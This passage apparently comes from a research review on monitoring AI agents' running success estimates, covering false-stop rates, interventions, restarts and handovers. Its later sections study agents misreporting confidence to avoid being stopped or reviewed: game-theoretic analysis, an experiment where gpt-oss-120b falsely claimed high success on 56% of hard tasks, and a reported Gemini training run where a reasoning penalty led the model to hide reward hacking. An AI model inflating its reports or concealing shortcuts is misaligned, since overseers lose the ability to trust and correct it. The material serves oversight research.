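StopLoss labels every window of a failed run as failing, but most steps in a failed run look ordinary. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure, in five collections of dialogues and agent runs. The models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the dialogue or run. A trigger that fires much earlier has to rely on weak signs or on the difficulty of the task.

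Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tried labels that reflect this. They marked a web agent's run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and used another language model to locate that error afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on these labels stopped about 28% of successful runs, while monitors trained to treat every step of a failed run as failing stopped 87% to 93%. This is partly because the second kind of label marks more steps as failing, which raises all the scores. An overseer could correct for that with a higher threshold.

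Pan and colleagues also compared signals at fixed rates of false stops. A failure counts as caught only if the monitor stops the run at or after the uncorrected error.

| Signal | Failures caught with 5% false stops | With 20% false stops |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 7% | 21% |
| Token probabilities, using a version of the regression by Zhang and colleagues | 21% | 41% |
| Visible behavior, such as repeated actions and errors, plus agreement among repeated queries | 20% | 41% |

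Stated confidence did much worse than the other two, and even those missed about four in five failures when the overseer would accept few false stops. Each threshold was chosen on the same runs used to measure the results, so performance on new runs would probably be somewhat lower.

A more complex trigger can help a little. Baidya and colleagues trained one that uses the latest text and the elapsed time as well as the estimate, and lets the overseer choose how much to value accuracy over an early alarm. Its best accuracy on AppWorld was 79%, compared with 77% for a plain threshold on the same estimate. The two were about equal on ALFWorld, but on customer-support conversations accuracy rose from 81% with the threshold to 87% with the trained trigger.

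### Using a monitor on a new agent

Overseers will often want to apply a monitor to an agent that didn't exist when the monitor was trained. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark predictor in *EarlyEval* for this situation. It has one classifier for success and one for failure, and it ends a run when either is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% threshold, it cut 26% of the steps for agents it had not been trained on. It changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average.

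On TerminalBench, with a threshold of 85%, predictions of success were right 82% of the time for an unfamiliar model but only 69% of the time for an unfamiliar scaffold, the program that runs the model and its tools. Predictions of failure were right more often, 88% of the time for the unfamiliar model and 92% for the unfamiliar scaffold.

Averages over many agents can hide a serious error on one of them. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a predictor of the same design on ten models' runs of SWE-bench Verified, each time training it without the model being tested. Across all ten models, after adjustment for each model's actual success rate, the predictor's confidence was too high by only 2 percentage points when it predicted success and 4 when it predicted failure.

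The predictor did much worse in two cases. When it ended GPT-5 mini's runs as successes, it was about 97% confident on average but right only 78% of the time, and it was still 14 points too confident after the adjustment. Its predictions that Claude Opus 4.6's runs would fail were 11 points too confident, so an overseer who acted on them would have stopped more good runs than expected. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the other models in the training data and when the audit divided the tasks into halves.

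The audit doesn't show whether these errors would recur for the same models on other tasks. On TerminalBench, the predictor never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. For Opus 4.6, the predictor's failure predictions were 6 points too confident, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −11 to 26. Cao recommends checking a monitor's calibration on each new agent before using the monitor to stop runs aggressively.

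### Letting some flagged runs finish

Such a check requires knowing how runs end. If the monitor stops every flagged run, nobody learns whether those runs would have succeeded, and those are the outcomes that matter most. Liang and colleagues could count false stops because they let every run finish and then worked out where the monitor would have stopped it. Once a monitor is actually stopping runs, the ones that still finish can show which failures it missed, but not which stops were false.

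An overseer can estimate the false-stop rate by letting a random share of flagged runs finish. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 1,000 runs, and the overseer stops 180 of them and lets 20 finish. If four of the 20 succeed, about 20% of the flagged runs would have succeeded if allowed to finish, and the overseer has probably lost around 36 successes. If 560 of the 800 unflagged runs also succeeded, the monitor flagged about 40 of the 600 runs that would have succeeded, a false-stop rate of nearly 7%.

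Twenty runs give only a rough answer, however. The 95% confidence interval for the share of flagged runs that are good is 6% to 44%. If 100 flagged runs finish and 20 succeed, the interval narrows to 13% to 29%. Getting this precision means finishing more runs that will probably fail, so it makes sense to let a large share of flagged runs continue when the agent or the tasks are new, and a smaller share once the error rate is well established.

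The choice has to be random, because if an engineer picks the flagged runs that look most promising, their success rate will overstate how many of the others would have succeeded. The engineer also shouldn't help with the sampled runs, since a correction can change the outcome. If letting a flagged agent continue on a live system would be risky, the overseer can save its state and finish the run later in an isolated copy.

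## What intervening does to the task

An alarm improves the outcome only if the overseer's response to it does. The overseer can respond in several ways, and each can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

| Response | What happens | How it can lose a good run |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | the agent reads a message and carries on | it abandons a correct approach |
| Undoing | the software reverses the last action and the agent tries again | the action was right |
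| Reflection | the agent reconsiders before acting | it talks itself out of a good action |
| Restart | the agent begins again, with or without its earlier work | the new attempt fails |
| Stop | the run ends | every stopped success is lost |
| Handover | a person or a stronger agent takes over | the newcomer misreads the situation |

Stopping a run can save money, as it did in StopLoss, but it leads to more solved tasks only if the overseer spends the savings on other attempts. The other interventions can rescue failing runs.

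An agent's estimate covers only the run as it stands, but an overseer deciding whether to intervene also needs the chance of success after intervening. If a run has a 40% chance of success when left alone, a warning helps only if it raises that chance. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, predict both chances separately. In ALFWorld, a household-chores game, they gave an agent outdated observations or withheld observations, then saved its state. They continued the run twice from that state, once after making the agent look at its surroundings again and once without. They then used models trained on these pairs to decide when to make the agent look again. In 300 test runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, a net gain of nine runs, and the system never interrupted an agent whose observations were correct.

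### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the same tasks with and without a monitor that intervenes. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but completes with the intervention, and a disruption is the reverse. The change in the success rate is

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures recovered and d is the share of successes disrupted. The change is positive only when

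p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent running on Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The threshold is therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, and the expected change is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. In 1,000 tasks, the intervention would rescue about 107 and lose about 62. It helps despite spoiling more than half of the successes because there are so few successes to spoil.

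The full evaluation used 202 tasks, each attempted three times, and the agent failed 94% of the attempts. At that failure rate, the pilot's values of r and d predict a gain of 8 points. The actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the type of intervention. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size, perhaps partly because it had so few successes from which to estimate d. Its figures are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs, with the intervention turning nine of them into failures. The gain of 2.8 points had a p-value of 0.014, but the researchers tested four variants. If the reported p-value isn't already corrected for that, the correction would raise it to about 0.056.

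The formula holds by definition for the runs used to calculate r and d. It makes a prediction only when someone applies those rates to other runs. Both rates also include chance. An agent that solves a task half the time will sometimes succeed alone and fail with a monitor, even if the monitor has no effect. Xiao and colleagues removed this problem by continuing runs from the same saved state with randomness switched off.

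### A monitor that scored well and did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained their 0.6-billion-parameter monitor on steps from HotPotQA and GAIA, a test of general assistants. On steps from 21 other tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.94. The monitor intervened when it predicted a chance of failure above 60%, up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. It either undid the action or kept it and added a warning. The researchers tried both responses with raw and recalibrated predictions, for a total of four variants.

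| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with intervention, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
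| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

No variant helped any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the best variant. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46% because repeated interruptions used up its steps.

All the disruptions on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, Qwen correctly named "gweilo" as a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which the grader marked wrong.

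Changing the threshold did not fix the problem. Even at the best threshold, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 3 points lower than without interventions. Forbidding interventions before step 5 worked about as well as the best threshold on HotPotQA. But on ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the gains from intervening, and Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with undoing and 5.8% with warnings.

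The AUROC of 0.94 probably overstates how well the monitor worked in live runs. There were only 21 test tasks, so the score could largely reflect which of them were hard. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks, the monitor intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen had solved 58 of the 100 alone. At least 36 of those 78 were therefore tasks Qwen had solved without help. The success rate was 51% with the monitor at its usual threshold and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. That difference is too small to show that the monitor's timing was better than random.

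A better monitor would lower d by leaving more good runs alone, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter monitor, but they used the same narrow data and it predicted no better. They didn't test that monitor or a frontier model in live interventions.

They also estimated the benefit of a perfect monitor by counting only the runs that intervention rescued. On HotPotQA, undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 points. Picking the better of two complete runs, also with perfect knowledge, would rescue more failures, adding 6.7 to 11.0 points.

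That ceiling applies to a very simple correction. The standard warning contained only a monitor's prediction that the action would lead to failure and a request to reconsider. A more specific warning, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's success rate from 50% to 54% but lowered MiniMax's from 37% to 25%. Neither warning included new facts, such as a test result, so a correction that did might have a higher ceiling.

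### Reflecting midway or starting again

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a method called AUQ. The agent writes its confidence and a short explanation beside each action, and both stay in its context. If the confidence is below a threshold, by default 85%, the software holds the action back and asks the agent to address the concerns in its explanation. The agent produces three alternatives, revising each up to three times. The software adds up the confidence behind each distinct action and carries out the one with the highest total. Rejected actions never reach the environment, so they don't have to be undone.

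On 140 ALFWorld tasks, AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. It recovered 20 of the 51 tasks that the agent had failed alone (r = 39%) and disrupted five of the 89 that the agent had solved (d ≈ 6%). At these rates, intervening raises the success rate whenever the agent alone fails more than roughly 13% of tasks. On WebShop, AUQ raised the success rate from 29.3% to 42.9%.

Some of the gain probably came from generating several options. A majority vote among six samples at every step, without reflection, reached 69.5% on ALFWorld. Reflection also made the agent's confidence less reliable, often raising it more in failed runs than in successful ones. In one disrupted run, the agent had correctly identified a pen, but then wondered whether it was a pencil, went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

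Li and colleagues compared AUQ with *BrowseConf* (2025), a method that waits until the agent has finished. It accepts the answer if the agent's final confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise starts again, making at most ten attempts. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the basic version returns the most confident answer, so a needless restart doesn't necessarily throw away a correct one. Li and colleagues used a version that tells the agent its previous answer was probably wrong.

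They set the thresholds at 80% for reflection and 90% for restarting, and counted all the steps spent on reflections and retries. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate on all three research benchmarks for both models they tested. This fits their finding that confidence was a weak predictor of the outcome until the end.

The two evaluations don't necessarily conflict. An ALFWorld agent changes its surroundings with each action, so catching a mistake before acting can save many steps. A research agent can simply drop a bad line of search, and its low confidence may concern only the next search, not the whole task.

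AUQ's own test on research tasks used a different measure, another language model's grades of long reports. The best version of AUQ scored 52.1 out of 100, compared with 50.6 for the strongest competing systems. In that test, the agent reflected while planning its searches, before carrying them out. Retrying isn't always better either. On ALFWorld, AUQ did better than Reflexion, an earlier method that reached 67.9% on its third attempt, with two failed attempts to learn from.

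### Keeping the work when restarting

A restart normally discards useful work along with the mistakes. The coding system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* starts a new conversation but offers the agent its earlier edits as a patch. The patch isn't applied by default and is labelled as unverified, and the agent can inspect, apply or discard it. The new conversation leaves out the earlier reasoning, which might lead the agent to repeat the same mistake.

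The researchers tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each. With a monitor set to flag about 25% of successful runs, the percentages they report work out to these counts:

| Response to the alarm | Recovered, of 114 flagged failures | Lost, of 80 flagged successes | Success rate over all 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| Restart from nothing | 23 | 22 | 66.8% |
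| Restart with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% |

Both kinds of restart used the same monitor and alarms, so the difference came from how the system responded to an alarm. Keeping the edits made false alarms much less harmful, because the agent could often pick up where it had stopped. The system waits for the agent to finish its current edits before restarting. Cutting the run off immediately more than doubled the share of flagged successes that the system lost.

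The better restart used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish once, while restarting from nothing used 18% more. The researchers did not compare the better restart with using the same number of tokens to run complete second attempts and choosing between attempts at the end, which might work as well.

Advice during the run had opposite effects on two agents. When Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the work and suggested corrections, the success rate of the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. An overseer therefore can't assume that an intervention that helped one agent will help its successor.

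### Intervening on a diagnosed problem

Agents often correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by web and desktop agents, and the agents corrected 725 of them without help. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed at the next step and later returned to the airline's site. The share of errors corrected ranged from 33% to 66% across four sets of runs. These are local errors, so fixing one doesn't mean the agent completed the task.

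A high recovery rate after an intervention is hard to interpret without comparing it to the rate in similar runs with no intervention. *Wink* (2026) reports that 91% of coding runs recovered after a single correction, as judged by a language model, but some of those runs would probably have recovered anyway.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for their own system in *Sentry*. Sentry reads the agent's last five steps and intervenes only if it can name a problem. If an action is invalid, it asks for a valid one. If the agent is repeating itself or making claims that its observations don't support, Sentry describes the problem and adds up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. It then watches the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent recovers.

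The researchers took 200 points where Sentry gave this kind of guidance and continued the run from each point with and without it. The agent got past the immediate problem 60.5% of the time with guidance and 33.5% without. The final score was better with guidance in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

The full Sentry system, which checks whether the agent needs help, raised the average reward of a Qwen3.5-9B agent on WebShop from 0.170 to 0.468. Without that check, the reward fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone. Sentry made its judgments with the same small model that ran the agent. Even so, human reviewers agreed with 82% of its verdicts on recovery. Sentry also outperformed the other interventions with GPT-OSS-120B.

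These results are more favorable than those of Vasudev and colleagues, but an overseer can't get the same benefit from a running success estimate alone, because an estimate of 30% doesn't show whether the agent is repeating a search or has misunderstood the question. The estimate might still help the overseer decide when to run a diagnosis.

### Handing the task to a person

A person may be able to finish a task that the agent can't, so r could be much higher than for a warning. But people's time is expensive, and they have to work out what the agent has done. Suppose a success is worth $50, a person would complete the task 90% of the time and their help costs $20 more than letting the agent finish. If the agent's chance of success is q, handing over pays when

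50 × (0.9 − q) > 20

so the overseer should do it when q is below 50%. If the agent has left such a mess that the person would succeed only 70% of the time, q must be below 30%. An early handover can therefore be worth more than a late one, but early estimates are also less informative.

The evidence on handovers comes mainly from transfers between models. *LEASH* (2026) passes stalled computer tasks from a weak agent to a stronger one. In one case, the weak agent spent 23 steps failing to install a LibreOffice extension. The stronger agent took over, switched to typed commands and installed it. It had read in the transcript that a weaker agent had tried and failed, which may have encouraged it to change approach. Individual cases like this show that a handover can work, but not how often it works better than leaving the agent alone.

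People need a shorter account than a full transcript. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design proposal, proposes giving them a summary of the task, its current status, the next action, any obstacles and the applicable rules. It also suggests letting an agent ask a person one question instead of handing over the whole task. For example, if a customer with two orders asks to cancel one, the agent can ask which, and follow a default if nobody replies in time.

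An agent that decides when to hand over can also abandon runs that would have succeeded. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents on repairs blocked by a fault, with and without a tool for escalating the problem. It counts cases where an agent keeps trying, including by making unsafe requests, after it has enough evidence that the fault will persist. It also counts cases where the agent gives up on a fault it could have worked around. There seem to be no experiments in which real people take over runs because of a low success estimate.

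### When a failing run does damage

The formula for recoveries and disruptions treats all failures alike, as do most of these benchmarks. But an agent that runs out of steps has done less harm than one that deletes a customer's records. In the previous section's example, a success was worth $50 and finishing cost $10, so stopping paid only when the chance of success was below 20%. If a failure would also cause $200 of damage, continuing is worth

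50q − 10 − 200(1 − q) = 250q − 210

dollars, and the overseer should stop the run unless q is above 84%.

Stopping can do damage too. If the agent is halfway through moving a database and cleaning up would cost $60, continuing is better whenever q is above 60%. The overseer should therefore check the task's state before acting on a low estimate.

Undoing and restarting are also less reliable outside a test environment. Vasudev and colleagues could restore the environment after each reversed action, and a coding agent can return to an earlier version of its files. But an agent can't unsend an email, and if it restarts after making a payment, it might pay again.

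*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents by interrupting them after their actions have already changed a site. The interruptions were new user instructions, such as adding or withdrawing a requirement, rather than alarms about failure. Even capable agents often continued on old assumptions or failed to reconcile their earlier actions with the new request. An agent corrected midway through a task could make the same mistakes. Requiring approval before an irreversible action is safer than waiting for the agent's estimate to fall.

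## How agents can misreport their chances when the report has consequences

If an overseer stops every run with an estimate below 50%, an agent that gains by continuing also gains by reporting at least 50%. Most of the accuracy figures above came from experiments in which the estimate had no effect on the run, so the agents had little reason to misreport it. When the estimate does affect the run, it can be wrong because the agent deliberately misreports its chances, not only because it misjudges them.

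### Telling misreporting from error

An agent misreports when it states a number that differs from its own best estimate. If it believes its report of 90% but only 40% of its runs succeed, it has made an honest mistake. Both cases look like poor calibration when judged by outcomes alone, so showing that an agent misreported requires evidence of what it knew.

Researchers can test for misreporting by telling the agent its true chance of success and checking whether it reports that number, by asking the same question with and without something at stake, or by comparing the agent's estimates with its choices. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models accepted and declined work in line with their own inflated estimates, even when this cost them money, which suggests the estimates were honest mistakes.

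An agent can also misreport its chances without lying, because its reasoning is biased. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training on rewards can favor motivated reasoning even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to interpret ambiguous test results too favorably and convince itself that its chance of success is 85%. Its report would match its conclusion, so a test for lying would not detect the bias. Comparing its estimates with and without stakes still might.

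### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The direction of the distortion depends on what the overseer does with the number.

| What the overseer does | Report that benefits the agent |
|---|---|
| Stops or replaces runs with low estimates | too high, to keep working |
| Gives the task to the most confident agent | too high, to win the task |
| Reviews only work with low estimates | too high, to avoid a review |
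| Excuses failures that the agent predicted | too low, to have an excuse |
| Rates agents by how often their confident claims hold up | too low, to look reliable |
| Gives struggling agents more budget or help | too low, to get the help |

These incentives can affect an agent even if it has no human-like desires. If training rewards completed tasks and gives no reward for stopped runs, reports that keep runs going will lead to more reward on average, and training will make them more common. An agent might also infer the advantage of such reports from its instructions, without this training.

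### When the estimate decides which outcomes anyone sees

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. The guarantee can fail, for example, with the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which is 1 for a success minus the squared error of the estimate. Under this reward, an honest agent whose true chance of success is q expects to earn q² if nobody acts on its estimate.

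Now suppose the overseer stops every run with an estimate below a threshold τ, and a stopped run earns zero. An agent whose true chance is below τ can report τ, keep working and expect to earn

q − [q(1 − τ)² + (1 − q)τ²] = τ(2q − τ)

An agent's average reward for reporting exactly the threshold τ is positive whenever its true chance of success, q, is more than half of τ. With a threshold of 50%, an agent gains by reporting 50% whenever its true chance is between 25% and 50%. For example, an agent with a true chance of 30% earns nothing if it reports honestly, but 0.05 on average if it reports 50%.

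A different reward can lead the agent to understate its chances. If it loses the squared error on finished runs and nothing on stopped ones, an agent with a 60% chance of success expects to lose 0.24 by reporting honestly, but nothing by reporting 40% and being stopped. In ordinary forecasting, adding 1 to every score doesn't change the incentives, but adding 1 only to finished runs here would give the agent a higher expected score for continuing than for stopping.

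Economists and computer scientists encountered this problem in decision markets, where people bet on what would happen under each of several decisions. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a decision maker who always picks the action with the best forecast can't rely on ordinary scoring to keep a forecaster honest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The company pays each new forecaster for improving on the last forecast, but only on the forecast for the investment it makes.

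The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Nobody tests a forecast about an action that the company doesn't take. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except one action, which one gives a 10% chance of success and the other 90%. If the company can never take that action, any given report earns both forecasters the same expected payment. The same report is therefore the most profitable for both, even though it must be dishonest for at least one of them.

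### Why leaving some chance of every action restores honesty

Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest only if every action keeps some chance of happening. The decision maker then divides the ordinary score by the probability of the action taken:

score = ordinary score / probability of the action

If the decision maker takes an action one time in ten, a forecast about that action counts ten times as much when the action is taken. On average, each forecast then gets the score it would have received if the decision maker had tried every action. The same reasoning applies to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he is unlikely to grade, unless every question has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones count for more.

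An agent's running estimate concerns only what happens if the run continues, so the overseer only has to ensure that every run has some chance of continuing. Suppose the overseer lets one in ten runs with low estimates finish, chosen at random, and multiplies their rewards by ten. For an agent with a true chance of 30%, the expected rewards are:

| What happens to estimates below 50% | Reward for reporting 30% | Reward for reporting 50% |
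|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops every run | 0 | 0.05 |
| One run in ten finishes and counts ten times | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Honest reporting now earns the agent more reward than misreporting at every level of confidence, because the average reward is the same as if the overseer never stopped anything.

However, the overseer has to finish some runs that will probably fail, and the rewards become erratic. In this example, an honest agent earns 5.1 if the sampled run succeeds and −0.9 if it fails. If the overseer finished only one run in a hundred, those figures would be 51 and −9. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) makes the general point that lowering the probability of taking inferior actions makes the rewards more variable and the decision maker's worst-case loss larger. Very rare audits could therefore be a poor training signal, even though the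 incentive is correct on average.

### When the agent prefers one decision

An agent can have a reason to misreport even if the overseer sees every outcome. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can check the forecast against the weather wherever she holds the ceremony, but the forecaster may accept a slightly worse accuracy score to get the decision he wants.

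An agent that benefits from avoiding a review can also gain by overstating its chances. Suppose the overseer reviews any work with an estimate below 80%, and everyone eventually learns whether the work succeeded. Suppose also that the agent values avoiding a review as much as lowering its Brier score by 0.04. Overstating its chance by 20 percentage points raises its expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04, and a smaller overstatement raises it by less. The agent therefore gains by reporting 80% whenever its true chance is between 60% and 80%.

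Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which takes a proper score and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In this example, the overseer would deduct 0.04 whenever it skips the review. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the decision, so its best report is again its true estimate. Boutilier proves that every rule that guarantees honesty in this setting has this form.

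The overseer will rarely know the agent's preference exactly. If avoiding a review is worth 0.05 to the agent and the overseer deducts only 0.04, the remaining benefit of 0.01 is enough to shift an estimate by up to 10 percentage points, since 0.1² = 0.01. Such small distortions do limited damage because they change the decision only for estimates near the threshold, where the overseer loses little by choosing wrongly. Keeping the threshold secret would also weaken the incentive to misreport, but the agent could still guess that a higher estimate is safer.

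Stopping a run creates both problems, because it hides whether the agent would have succeeded and the agent may prefer to continue. Neither model covers both. Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters don't care which action the decision maker takes, and Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. An overseer could in principle let some runs continue at random and compensate the agent when it stops others. But nobody knows how much continuing is worth to a language model. The training reward gives a starting point for an estimate, although the instructions for a particular task may matter more.

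### The Confidence Game

Most users can't score an agent's reports, so all they can do is stop using the agent. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied whether the threat of losing users' trust is enough to keep an agent honest.

In their game, a user has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or pay an agent 0.10 to try. A completed task is worth 1.00. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating is worth p − 0.10 on average and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate when p is above 60%.

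The agent privately learns whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports one of those two numbers. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most in fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able ones find 20% easy. The user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability make up its reputation, and she updates them after each report. She also learns from the outcome if she delegates, but if she does the task herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have failed.

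Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, meaning that such an agent could do better by misreporting. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She will take a report of 85% to mean that the task is easy. If the agent then fails, she will blame bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85% and collect the fee without looking dishonest.

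How often the agent lies depends on its reputation and on how much it values the current round. If its reputation would survive a failure, it always claims 85%. If one failure would cost it the next fee, it always claims 85% only when the current round makes up more than about 46% of its total payoff. When the current round makes up less than that, it lies about only some of the hard tasks.

An agent that expects to fail can also protect its record by reporting a low chance, because the user then does the task herself and sees no failure. It is harder to benefit from hiding that a task is easy. In equilibrium, agents do this only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest, because otherwise a high report is still the better sign of an easy task.

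### What a language model did in the game

To see whether a real model would behave this way, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it the payoffs, the user's beliefs and the true chance of success, and told it that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true chance. The model had to write down the payoff it expected from each report in both rounds, then choose the report that would maximize its total payoff. They collected 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of beliefs and payoff weights.

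The prompt gave the model its true chance of success on each task. The model still reported an 85% chance on 56% of the tasks where the true chance was 15%, so poor self-knowledge can't explain these false reports. The model almost never understated its chances, reporting them correctly on 98% of easy tasks.

The model misreported its chances less often than the theory predicts. When the only equilibrium was to claim an 85% chance of success every time, it made that claim on 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's stated payoffs implied that it expected delegation only 68% of the time.

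The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Five versions gave rates from 56% to 86%, and the main result comes from the version with the lowest. No version recommended a strategy or gave a worked example, but the main one gave the model a financial incentive and told it that false signals were possible. The result therefore shows that a model can act on such an incentive, but it doesn't measure how often agents come up with one themselves.

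In a second experiment, the model judged its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question both when simply asked for its confidence and as a strategic agent in the first round of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
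| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher reported chances of success. The rest came from a fall in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The fall persisted when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason.

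The reports were less informative in the game, which is clearer evidence of distortion. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well, and 56% of the reports were exactly 100%. When the model's plain confidence was below 60%, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Part of that shift could be ordinary variation, because questions chosen for unusually low first estimates tend to get higher second ones.

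### What the false reports cost the user

Arghal and colleagues then used the measured behavior to calculate how much a user would lose by taking reports at face value. On average, the false reports eliminated 68% of what she would have gained by using a fully honest agent instead of doing every task herself.

A user who knew exactly how often strategic agents lie could recover less than a third of the loss. The other 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, and recalibration can't restore it. For example, suppose 20% of a low-ability strategic agent's tasks are easy, and it reports at the measured rates. It claims an 85% chance of success on almost all of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, but only about 36% of the tasks with that claim will succeed. A user who knows this can refuse to hire the agent, but then she also gives up the easy tasks that it would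 have done well.

Having a larger share of able agents reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic and fewer than about 64% are able, a user who believes the reports does worse than she would with no agent. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the potential gain.

In the game, the agent reports its chances before the user delegates, not during a run, and the simulated user follows a formula. An overseer watching a run can read the transcript and compare successive estimates, which should make some false reports easier to spot, but the agent also has many more opportunities to adjust its reports. The 56% rate of false reports in this game therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents would inflate their chances midway through a task to avoid being stopped.

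### Penalizing the admission instead of the problem

Training that penalizes low estimates could teach an agent to stop reporting them without making it any more successful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an analogous case at Google, where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

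*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty led it to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

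This small run didn't contribute to any released model, and it involved written reasoning, not estimates of success. But an overseer who penalizes an agent for writing "30%" creates similar pressure. If the average estimate then rises, the overseer needs to check whether the agent's success rate rose too.

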